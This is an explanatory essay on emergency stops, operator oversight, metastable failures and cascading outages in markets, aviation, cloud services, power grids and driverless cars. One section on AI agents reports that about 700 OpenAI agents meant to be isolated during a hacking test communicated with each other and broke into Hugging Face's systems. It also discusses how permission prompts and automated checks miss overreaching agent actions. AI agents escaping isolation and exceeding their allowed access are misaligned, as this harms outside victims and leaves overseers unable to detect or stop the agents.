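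Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule already required brokers to have controls to block mistaken orders and orders above a preset limit.

### The stops that markets have now

Regulators have since added several layers of stops. These are the main ones:

| Stop | What sets it off | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
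| Market-wide circuit breaker (US shares) | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Halts trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day |
| The same | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Closes the market for the day |
| Limit Up-Limit Down (single US shares) | A price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average, usually 5% either way for large companies | Pauses trading in that share for five minutes |
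| Kill function (European Union) | Someone at the trading firm or the exchange uses it | Cancels the firm's unexecuted orders |

The market-wide breaker halted American trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange at once. Their monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. American rules don't prescribe a kill switch in the same terms, but the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the controls that regulators expect, including one that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

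A kill function would have repaired little of the damage at Knight by the time anyone used it, because it cancels pending orders but does not reverse completed trades. It also needs a person to decide to use it, whereas the circuit breakers act automatically.

### People as the slow part of the loop

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that decision is so hard to rely on. She pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

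People are bad at the first of these tasks. Experiments on wartime radar watchers had already shown that attention to a screen where little happens declines within about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer makes better or faster decisions than its operator, the operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look roughly acceptable.

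Operators lose skills that they don't use, so those who supervise a reliable machine gradually become less able to take over from it. They also need time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that workers in process plants would often come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but operators don't have that time in an emergency. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

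Psychologists later called the habit of trusting a machine over other evidence "automation bias". Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Experiments with professional flight crews have found similar mistakes.

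Soldiers made both kinds of error in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. As Breaking Defense reported, the first battery was in automatic mode, firing at apparent threats unless its crew intervened. The crew did not know how strongly the software was biased towards firing. Afterwards the army tried to put people back in charge by keeping its launchers on standby, but left the firing computer in automatic mode. When a false missile warning appeared, an officer ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired at once and killed an American pilot.

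The standby setting was meant to leave time for a human decision, but in practice the officer realized he had made the decision only after it was over.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen even when operators find the right switch. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the airflow. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On both flights, a single faulty sensor triggered it. Pilots could reverse the tilt with electric switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.

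On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the captain countered the software more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the electric power to the stabiliser and finished their flight.

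After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots of that procedure. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 followed part of it. About 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, they used two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor. The next MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still tilted well towards nose-down, and the same switches had disconnected the pilots' own electric controls for it. They could now move it only by turning a wheel beside their seats, which was connected to the mechanism by cable.

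The pilots could hardly turn the wheel. They were pulling hard on their control columns to keep the nose up, which raised the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. Air pressing on the raised elevators loaded the mechanism that the wheel had to move. This load increases roughly with the square of the speed, and the engines were still at takeoff power, taking the aircraft past its normal limit of 340 knots. An old technique is to stop pulling for a few seconds, let the nose drop and wind the wheel while the load is off, but the pilots had only just taken off and had little height to spare.

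About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the stabiliser moved on electric power again, so the crew had evidently turned the motor back on. Two short inputs raised the nose slightly. Then MCAS pushed it down once more, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later. All 157 people on board died, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

How far the crew contributed is disputed. The US National Transportation Safety Board held that they could have recovered the aircraft by properly following the existing procedures, including controlling its speed. But the board had earlier criticised the assumptions behind those procedures. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and begin to correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within about four seconds. Its tests had not reproduced the stall warning and the conflicting speed and height readings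 that came with a failed sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

Both criticisms may be fair. A better response would probably have saved the aircraft, but Boeing had little reason to expect one from an average crew amid several alarms. The cutout switch was most useful early on. Later, the switch still worked, but the crew was not strong enough to correct what MCAS had already done.

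### Stops that nobody uses

The delay can also be entirely human, even with a stop button in plain sight. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His clothes caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, but nobody pressed the button, and he died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats an escalator as the simplest case of a stop, because the danger is obvious and anyone present may press the button.

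Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about a dozen people passed the trapped man and that the first emergency call came about 18 minutes after his fall. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) instead reports that nobody had called the emergency services by the time a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. Two passers-by had briefly tried to help the man. The inspector on duty had started at 4:45 and was still working through the checklist for opening the station.

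On 31 July a woman's clothes caught in the same escalator. This time the rider in front of her hit the button, and the woman came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The button was no better than it had been in February. The first accident may have taught people about it, or it may have helped that someone was standing right there, but two cases are too few to tell.

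Even airline pilots, despite their training, rarely break off a landing when the rules require it. Airlines require a landing approach to be "stable" by a set height, which means that the aircraft is at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. If it isn't, the pilots must fly a go-around, in which they climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, published in 2017, reported that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around in only about 3% of those. Pilots therefore land in breach of the rule on roughly one approach in 26.

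Aviation Week's *Checklist* cites a Foundation study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway. A decision to go around could have prevented 83% of them. But pilots who break the rule and continue an unstable approach usually land normally, and a go-around uses fuel, takes time and has its own dangers.

The rule may also be part of the problem. In just over half of the accidents in that study, the approach was stable throughout and the flight went wrong only during the landing. Crews who see landings turn out better or worse than the approach suggested have some reason to doubt the rule, even if they would be safer obeying it.

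### Watching AI agents

People who use AI agents are now taking on the job that Bainbridge described. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined how people used its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

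Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs their attention, which may well be a better way to use that attention. But the figures can't show what users missed or how late they intervened. Approving every step is not much of a safeguard either. Anthropic has separately reported that Claude Code's users agree to 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, but someone used to approving almost all of them will find it easy to approve a dangerous one.

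The people in charge of a system may not know that there is something to stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate with each other during a test of their hacking skills. Some 700 of them then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later, so its staff would not have known to use even a perfect off-switch.

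### The price of stopping automatically

The obvious response to these problems is to stop the system automatically instead of relying on an operator. Engineers fit automatic protection to reactors and chemical plants because it can act within milliseconds and is not affected by boredom. But it will sometimes stop a system that was working properly, which engineers call a false trip.

Anthropic faced a trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing overreaching ones when it replaced many of Claude Code's permission requests with automatic checks by another AI model. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second, more careful check after it cut that figure to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from about 7% to 17%, in a sample of only 52 such actions.

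Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can make most stops mistaken when overreaching actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are overreaching. Checks with these error rates would block about eight of the ten, but also about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six stops would be mistaken. People who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the checks or switch them off. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes an agent ask for permission, but much more if it shuts down a power station.

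An automatic stop can also change how people behave before it is triggered. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted its stock markets for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed them for the day after a fall of 7%. It closed them on its first day and again three days later, less than half an hour after the opening. Many observers believed that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling, and that this triggered the halt sooner. Regulators suspended the scheme that week.

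MCAS responded quickly and automatically, but on both 737 MAX flights that crashed, it acted on a false sensor reading. When Boeing revised the software, it kept the automatic action but limited it. MCAS now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree, acts only once each time the nose is too high, and can't tilt the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on their columns.

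## Failures that sustain themselves after their cause is removed

Some failures continue after their cause is removed, because the system has settled into a bad state that sustains itself. For example, when a lorry breaks down on a motorway, the queue behind it can last until evening even if a tow truck clears the lorry within half an hour, because new drivers join the back as fast as others leave the front. Knight Capital's failure was different, because its engineers removed the wrong piece of software, so their repair could not have worked.

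A system that fails this way has two stable states under the same load, one good and one bad. A shock pushes it into the bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there, so undoing the shock is not enough to restore it. Engineers call this difference between entering and leaving the bad state hysteresis. The office thermostat has a harmless form of it. At 20°C its heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 18°C or at 22°C.

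### How retries keep a service down

Suppose a web service can answer 300 requests a second and receives 280. Its customers' apps resend a request once if they get no reply within two seconds. If the service goes down for five seconds, 1,400 new requests and 840 retries arrive in that time. When the service comes back, it has 2,240 requests to answer, or about seven and a half seconds of work.

The service takes requests in order of arrival, and by the time it reaches one, the app that sent it has stopped waiting. Every first attempt now fails, so apps send each request twice, and the load is 560 requests a second instead of 280. The service answers 300 a second, all too late, and the queue keeps growing. The original fault is over and every part works, but no customer gets an answer. Brooker (2021) describes a queue in the same state, with full throughput and no useful work.

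The service recovers only if demand falls below 150 requests a second, because retries double the load and the service can handle at most 300. The queue then shrinks until replies arrive in time, the retries stop, and demand can safely return to 280. Between 150 and 300 requests a second, the service may be healthy or useless, depending on what happened to it earlier.

The service stays overloaded because it keeps answering requests that have already expired. If it could discard them without using any capacity, all 300 of its answers each second would reach someone still waiting. It needs only 280, so it would catch up by itself.

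*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) treats such cases as a distinct class, metastable failures. (A distributed system is a program that runs across many computers.) A trigger, here the five-second outage, overloads the system. The overload creates extra work, which engineers call amplification. In the sustaining loop, this extra work keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

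### How much load is safe

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, extended this account and gave a rule for when a system will always recover. Its normal load has to be below

*C*_stable = *C* / (*w*_L × *w*_C)

Here *C* is the normal capacity, *w*_L is the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the load, and *w*_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. With one retry, *w*_L is 2 and *w*_C is 1, which gives the limit of 150. Allowing two retries lowers the limit to 100, and if apps retry forever, no load is safe.

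A system above the limit is vulnerable. It can run well for years until a large enough shock causes a failure that continues after the shock ends. Operators usually accept this risk because staying below the limit is expensive. The owner of the web service would have to leave half of its capacity idle to do so.

Huang and colleagues also describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which then replies too late. The cache refills only from replies that come in time, so it stays empty and the overload continues, even without retries.

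Very small differences can decide whether a vulnerable system recovers. Huang and colleagues ran a database on three computers, with a client that waited three seconds and retried up to four times. They briefly took away most of the main computer's processing power and then gave it back:

| Requests per second | Processing power removed | For how long | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
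| About 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| About 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| About 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the client was soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, and only about 600 of them succeeded. The researchers let it run for 500 seconds in case it recovered late, but it didn't.

An engineer who tested only the 9-second case would have concluded that the database was safe. This is one reason testing alone is a poor way to find these failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining testing with queueing theory and simulation to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable.

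### The recorded cases

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 incident reports and found 21 failures that seemed to be metastable. They added one from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Outages in the study most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

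Retries sustained the failure in over half of the public cases. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software bugs triggered about 45% of all the public cases and surges in demand about 35%, and many cases had more than one trigger. Engineers had to turn away some of the load in over half of the cases.

The Twitter case had a different loop. Programs regularly pause to clear memory they no longer need, and these pauses are longer when many requests are waiting. Longer pauses delay responses, so more requests wait. During a test at peak load, too many requests were failing, so engineers reduced the load in several steps. At one point the load was more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the queue was still over 50% longer than before the peak and the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only when engineers restarted it.

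These figures come from failures serious enough to be reported publicly, so milder ones may well be shorter. The reports often gave little detail, and Huang and colleagues marked several of their cases as only plausible. Brooker complains that the earlier paper overstates how new the idea is, since control engineers and people who study hospital queues have long known about similar problems. He still welcomes the attention to it, because computer scientists had written little about it.

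### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its Northern Virginia region had an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, gives all times in Pacific time.

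The fault was in the address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program drew up lists of working addresses, and three copies of a second program published them. That night one copy was running unusually slowly, and it published an old list over a newer one just as another copy was cleaning up old lists. The clean-up deleted the list in use, which left the database with no addresses, and neither program could repair the damage.

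From 11:48 p.m. nobody could open a new connection to the database through its usual address. Engineers had traced the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the addresses by 2:25, but the disruption continued after that.

But EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and has to renew it every few minutes. It needed DynamoDB to renew them, so leases had been running out for more than two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running carried on, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

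When the database came back, the lease manager began renewing the missing leases. There were so many that the renewals timed out before finishing and went back in the queue. This recovery work kept the lease manager overloaded even though the database was working again, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after several other attempts at recovery, they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected computers in the lease manager, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

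The next system then had hours of delayed network settings to send out, and until 10:36 many new machines started without a working connection. This seems to have been an ordinary backlog, which shrank once engineers reduced the load, but it set off a second loop. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, regularly test whether each machine is healthy. New machines failed the test while they lacked their settings and passed it later, so the load balancers kept removing good machines and putting them back. This slowed the testing system, and the delays triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity.

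At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the safeguard, and the connection errors stopped. The last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after the address records were repaired. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage disabled services outside Amazon for hours, including the messenger Signal.

### Cascades in power grids

Electricity grids can fail in a similar way without any queue. Suppose three parallel lines carry 70 megawatts each, and each has a relay that disconnects it above 100 megawatts to keep it from overheating. Lightning knocks out one line. Its power moves to the other two, which now carry 105 megawatts each, so their relays disconnect them as well. This causes a blackout, even though each relay responds correctly to the only line it can measure.

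Engineers call this a cascade, and a much larger one blacked out parts of North America in 2003. Undoing the trigger doesn't reverse the cascade. If a crew repairs the first line and reconnects it alone, that line has to carry all 210 megawatts and disconnects again at once. If the operator had quickly cut off customers using 10 megawatts after the lightning strike, the other two lines could have carried the remaining 200. Operators call this load shedding, and most grids do some of it automatically.

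Cascades can also spread through changes in voltage. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth many times a second without doing any useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines supply more reactive power than they absorb when they are lightly loaded, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

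Power stations disconnect themselves if the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage their equipment. But a station that was absorbing reactive power stops doing so when it disconnects, so the voltage rises further and the next station disconnects.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 this loop left mainland Spain and Portugal without electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts. Its *Expert Panel Final Report*, published in March 2026, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

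The panel found no single root cause. One problem was that Spain allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026) reports that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so Spain's limit left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts before disconnections could begin.

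Spain also had too few ways to bring the voltage down quickly. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so when they cut their output, they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising. Conventional power stations had to follow a reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but the rules set no response time and no financial penalty for missing the target, and some stations missed it.

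Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only by hand. Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators had disconnected some reactors when the swings lowered the voltage. They had also calmed the swings with measures that reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage again. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

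The panel's briefing gives all but the last of these times, which comes from Digital Substation:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | A further 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
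| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | Both countries were without power |

The second large loss came nineteen seconds after the first, and the whole system was down thirteen seconds later. Nobody in a control room could have worked out what was happening and chosen a remedy in that time.

Automatic load shedding started but did not stop the cascade. It responds to a fall in frequency, which usually means that a grid has too little generation, as this one did by then. But disconnecting customers also reduces the power flowing through the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Both effects tend to raise the voltage, when stopping this cascade required lowering it.

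The panel found that many protection settings in Spain broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Enlit World reported that a Spanish government committee had already blamed "apparently improper" disconnections, among other causes. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, was represented on the panel and denied any wrongdoing. Better settings would probably have slowed the cascade but might not have stopped it, because even a correctly set plant could disconnect at a voltage close to the highest that Spain allowed.

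### Breaking the loop

The simplest way to end the failure is to reduce the load, but it has to fall below a threshold. The owner of the web service would have to turn away almost half of the customers to bring demand from 280 requests a second to below 150. Reducing it to only 200 would turn away 80 customers a second without ending the failure. Engineers seldom know the threshold during an outage, and Huang and colleagues found that this uncertainty prolongs repairs.

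Waiting also makes recovery take longer. In ten minutes the service's queue grows by about 156,000 requests. If demand then fell to 100 requests a second, the service would need about 26 minutes to clear them, and nearly all of that work would be useless. Restarting the service with an empty queue is much quicker, which may be why engineers so often do it, as at Twitter and AWS. But a restart discards every queued request, including any that somebody still wanted answered.

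Demand may also return all at once after a restart, so operators usually have to let it back in slowly. AWS started to relax its limits on EC2 at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m. Until then, the limits caused error messages for some customers, even though the machines they wanted were available again.

After a complete blackout, a grid has to be restarted in stages because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric ones. Each supplies a small area, and operators add customers and generators at the same pace before joining the areas together. In Spain and Portugal, some of the first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting, Power Peak Digest reports. Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's at 4:00 a.m. Electricity from France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel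 to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), published by ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators.

Those links had disconnected during the cascade, and that probably spared other countries. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the loss of synchronism from spreading further into Europe. Apart from a small area of southern France that briefly lost power, the rest of the continent noticed nothing. But splitting a network also cuts the failing part off from help. Spain and Portugal were already short of generation when they lost their neighbours' support. (Engineers can plan in advance where a network should split, so that each part has a better chance of surviving.)

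More capacity can also break the loop, if someone can add it in time. The web service would need to answer more than 560 requests a second, nearly double its normal capacity. A database that has lost a cache that handled 99% of its requests would need about a hundred times its usual capacity.

A less drastic method is to disable whatever sustains the loop, for example by telling apps to stop retrying. But the extra work that sustains a failure usually comes from something useful. Retries help when a single message gets lost, and the safeguard that AWS switched off for four and a half hours normally protects customers from faulty equipment. AWS later decided to keep the safeguard but limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, and to slow incoming work in some of its systems when the queue gets long.

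Engineers who misunderstand a loop can make it stronger while trying to prevent the next failure. Huang and colleagues recount that after an outage in April 2013, Spotify's engineers made their software record much more detail about failed requests so that they could study the problem. In June, a surge in demand caused requests to fail again. The servers now had to write the extra records for each failure, and this added work caused still more requests to fail.

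## When the control channel fails together with the system

During the AWS outage, engineers could still reach the computers they wanted to restart. This isn't always possible, because commands and readings often depend on the same network, power supply or software that the engineers are trying to repair. One fault can then remove both the service and the means of restoring it, as when a storm cuts power to a village and to the phone mast that the repair crew relies on.

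Suppose a service fails on one day in a thousand, and so do the tools for repairing it. If the failures are independent, both will happen on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one service failure in ten also disables the tools, it will happen about once in 27 years. The tools work on 999 days out of a thousand in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, the owner needs to know how often the tools work on days when the service is down.

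### The 2003 blackout

The cascade of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, on the network of a utility called FirstEnergy, whose operators relied on a computer system to warn them when a line disconnected. The final report of a joint American and Canadian task force (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control centre |
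| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:14 | | The alarm program stops working |
| 2:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
| 2:32 | | A neighbouring utility phones about the line, but the operators have seen nothing |
| 2:41 | | The server running the alarm program fails and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 | | The backup fails |
| 3:05 | Another major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
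| 3:08 | | Computer staff restart the servers, but the alarm program still doesn't work |
| 3:32 and 3:41 | Two more major lines disconnect | No alarm |
| 3:42 | | The computer staff learn from an operator that the alarms have failed |
| 4:05 | A further line disconnects and the cascade begins | |
| 4:13 | The cascade is almost over | |

The backup server didn't help because the alarm program was still stalled when the server took it over. The computer staff knew from an automatic message that a server had failed, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The operators had no reason to ask, because a screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is running normally or the alarm program has stopped.

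FirstEnergy had lost its sensing but could still send commands. The task force found that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 would have prevented the cascade. Several callers had given the operators better information than their screens did, but the operators put the reports together too late. A full restart of the computer system might have brought the alarms back, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already in trouble and they would have had even fewer displays during the restart.

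The software's manufacturer later traced the alarm failure to a rare timing error in the code rather than to trouble on the grid, so the two problems coincided partly by bad luck. But a silent failure makes such a coincidence more likely, because people usually repair a visible fault within minutes, while a hidden one may last until they need the equipment. Utilities regained control only after the collapse, as they rebuilt the grid in stages. Some American customers waited four days for power.

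### Outages at Google and Facebook

Google's outage of 2 June 2019 began with routine maintenance at one site. According to Google Cloud's incident report, an automatic program was supposed to shut down some of the computing jobs there. Because of two configuration mistakes and a software bug, it also shut down the jobs that control Google's network, including some at other sites. These jobs work out which routes data should take.

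Google had designed the network to keep running for a while on the last routes it had received. It did so for several minutes, but then the connections between some sites withdrew their routes, which greatly reduced capacity. Engineers received an alert within two minutes of the congestion starting, but their diagnostic tools relied on the same crowded network as customers, so monitoring the network and sending it commands both became slow and unreliable. Some engineers travelled to secure sites that Google keeps for emergencies, and others lowered the priority of less urgent traffic to make room.

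The engineers did not find the cause and halt the maintenance program until 1:01 p.m., more than an hour after the maintenance began. They then had to restart the control jobs and rebuild the configuration data that the jobs had lost at several sites. Full service returned at 4:10 p.m. The outage was partial. Data Center Frontier reports that while it lasted, YouTube lost 10% of its views worldwide and Google's storage service lost 30% of its traffic.

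Facebook lost its whole network on 4 October 2021. According to its engineering report (Facebook, 2021), somebody doing maintenance issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network linking its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. A checking tool was supposed to block such commands, but it had a bug.

An automatic rule then made the problem worse. Facebook has servers at several sites that translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If a site can't reach the data centres, it stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet, so that users go to a healthy site instead. The rule is sensible when one site has a fault, but that day every site had lost the backbone, so they all stopped announcing their locations. The address servers were still running but had become unreachable.

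The engineers could no longer log in to the data centres, and many of their internal tools didn't work without the address servers. Facebook's "out-of-band" network, a separate way in for emergencies, was also down, so the company sent people to the data centres. They needed extra time to get in and to work on the equipment, because Facebook had deliberately made both difficult. Once the backbone was working, the engineers restored services gradually, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the software. The outage lasted about six hours.

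This is Facebook's own account, but outside evidence supports its order of events. The monitoring company ThousandEyes saw errors around the world before the address servers disappeared, which fits with the backbone failing first.

Facebook argued that the physical security was worth the slower recovery, since it protects the company every day and such outages should be rare. That seems reasonable, though the company is judging its own decision. Any extra access route for engineers could also let in attackers, who do look for such routes. In 2017, the Triton malware targeted the safety controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in an emergency. Separate control networks are a common remedy for shared dependence, but Facebook's experience shows that a nominally separate network can still fail with the main one.

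### Lost-link behaviour

Engineers can drive to a data centre, but they can't usually reach a satellite or an aircraft in flight. Designers therefore program the machine with lost-link behaviour, a plan to follow when contact ends. A drone might climb to improve reception, fly to a set point, circle while it tries to reconnect, then return to base and land. A driverless car might pull over or stop where it is.

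A machine that loses its control signal can't tell from that alone whether its antenna has broken, a hill is in the way or the control room has lost power. If it starts its plan for lost contact after two seconds, every short interruption will disrupt its work, but if it waits ten minutes, it may travel a long way with nobody in charge. Whoever wrote the plan also had to guess where the machine would be and which of its parts would still be working.

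A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its pilot deliberately started its plan for a lost control link. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's console had frozen and that he moved to a second one, skipping the checklist step of matching its levers to those on the first. One lever was set to cut off fuel, so the engine stopped. The drone switched to its battery and began shutting down electrical equipment to save power.

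The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. Following procedure, he turned off the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link plan, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until contact returned. Without engine power, the drone couldn't climb. It sank too low for the ground station's signal to reach it, and the crew never regained control. Nobody was hurt.

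The stored plan may also fail to start. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight from Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base, but the Navy said a software fault prevented this. Instead, it flew 23 miles towards Washington and entered restricted airspace. After roughly half an hour, the operators re-established the link from another ground station and brought it back. A lost-link plan depends on the machine's own software, so a fault in that software can disable the plan.

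No spare ground station could help the operators of Galaxy 15, an Intelsat communications satellite that stopped responding to commands on 5 April 2010. It kept relaying television signals at full power while it drifted out of its assigned position. It makes sense for a communications satellite to keep working when it loses contact with the ground, since its customers still want their programmes. But Galaxy 15 was drifting past other satellites that used the same frequencies, so it could have interfered with their broadcasts. Their owners had to plan around it, and one moved its satellite to keep clear.

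Intelsat sent well over 150,000 commands without success. Eventually the satellite could no longer keep itself pointed at the Earth, so its solar panels turned away from the Sun and its battery ran flat. The electronics restarted, and on 23 December the satellite accepted commands again. Engineers had predicted this sequence but expected it months earlier. The restart worked because it needed no command and because losing power cleared the fault, which the manufacturer blamed on an electrostatic discharge that froze the electronics.

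### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The traffic lights went out, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The cars could probably still exchange messages with Waymo, but the company didn't have enough people to answer them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a person before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that answers were late. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

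*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but it may have confused stops with cars, since one car can stop several times. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

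San Francisco's dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how staff respond to a car's request with advice, which the car's software may reject. The staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

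### Why simultaneous requests swamp the staff

That ratio may be adequate on a normal day. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, each car sends a request about once an hour, and each answer takes a minute on average. That makes ten requests a minute, which keep ten people busy on average. If the cars' problems are unrelated, the requests arrive at random and the number of people needed usually stays within a few of ten. With 20 people on duty, only about one request in 270 has to wait, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes the length of each answer varies at random.

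If the traffic lights fail, all 600 cars send a request at once. The staff can answer 20 a minute, so the last car waits half an hour, even though the company has twice the staff it needs on average.

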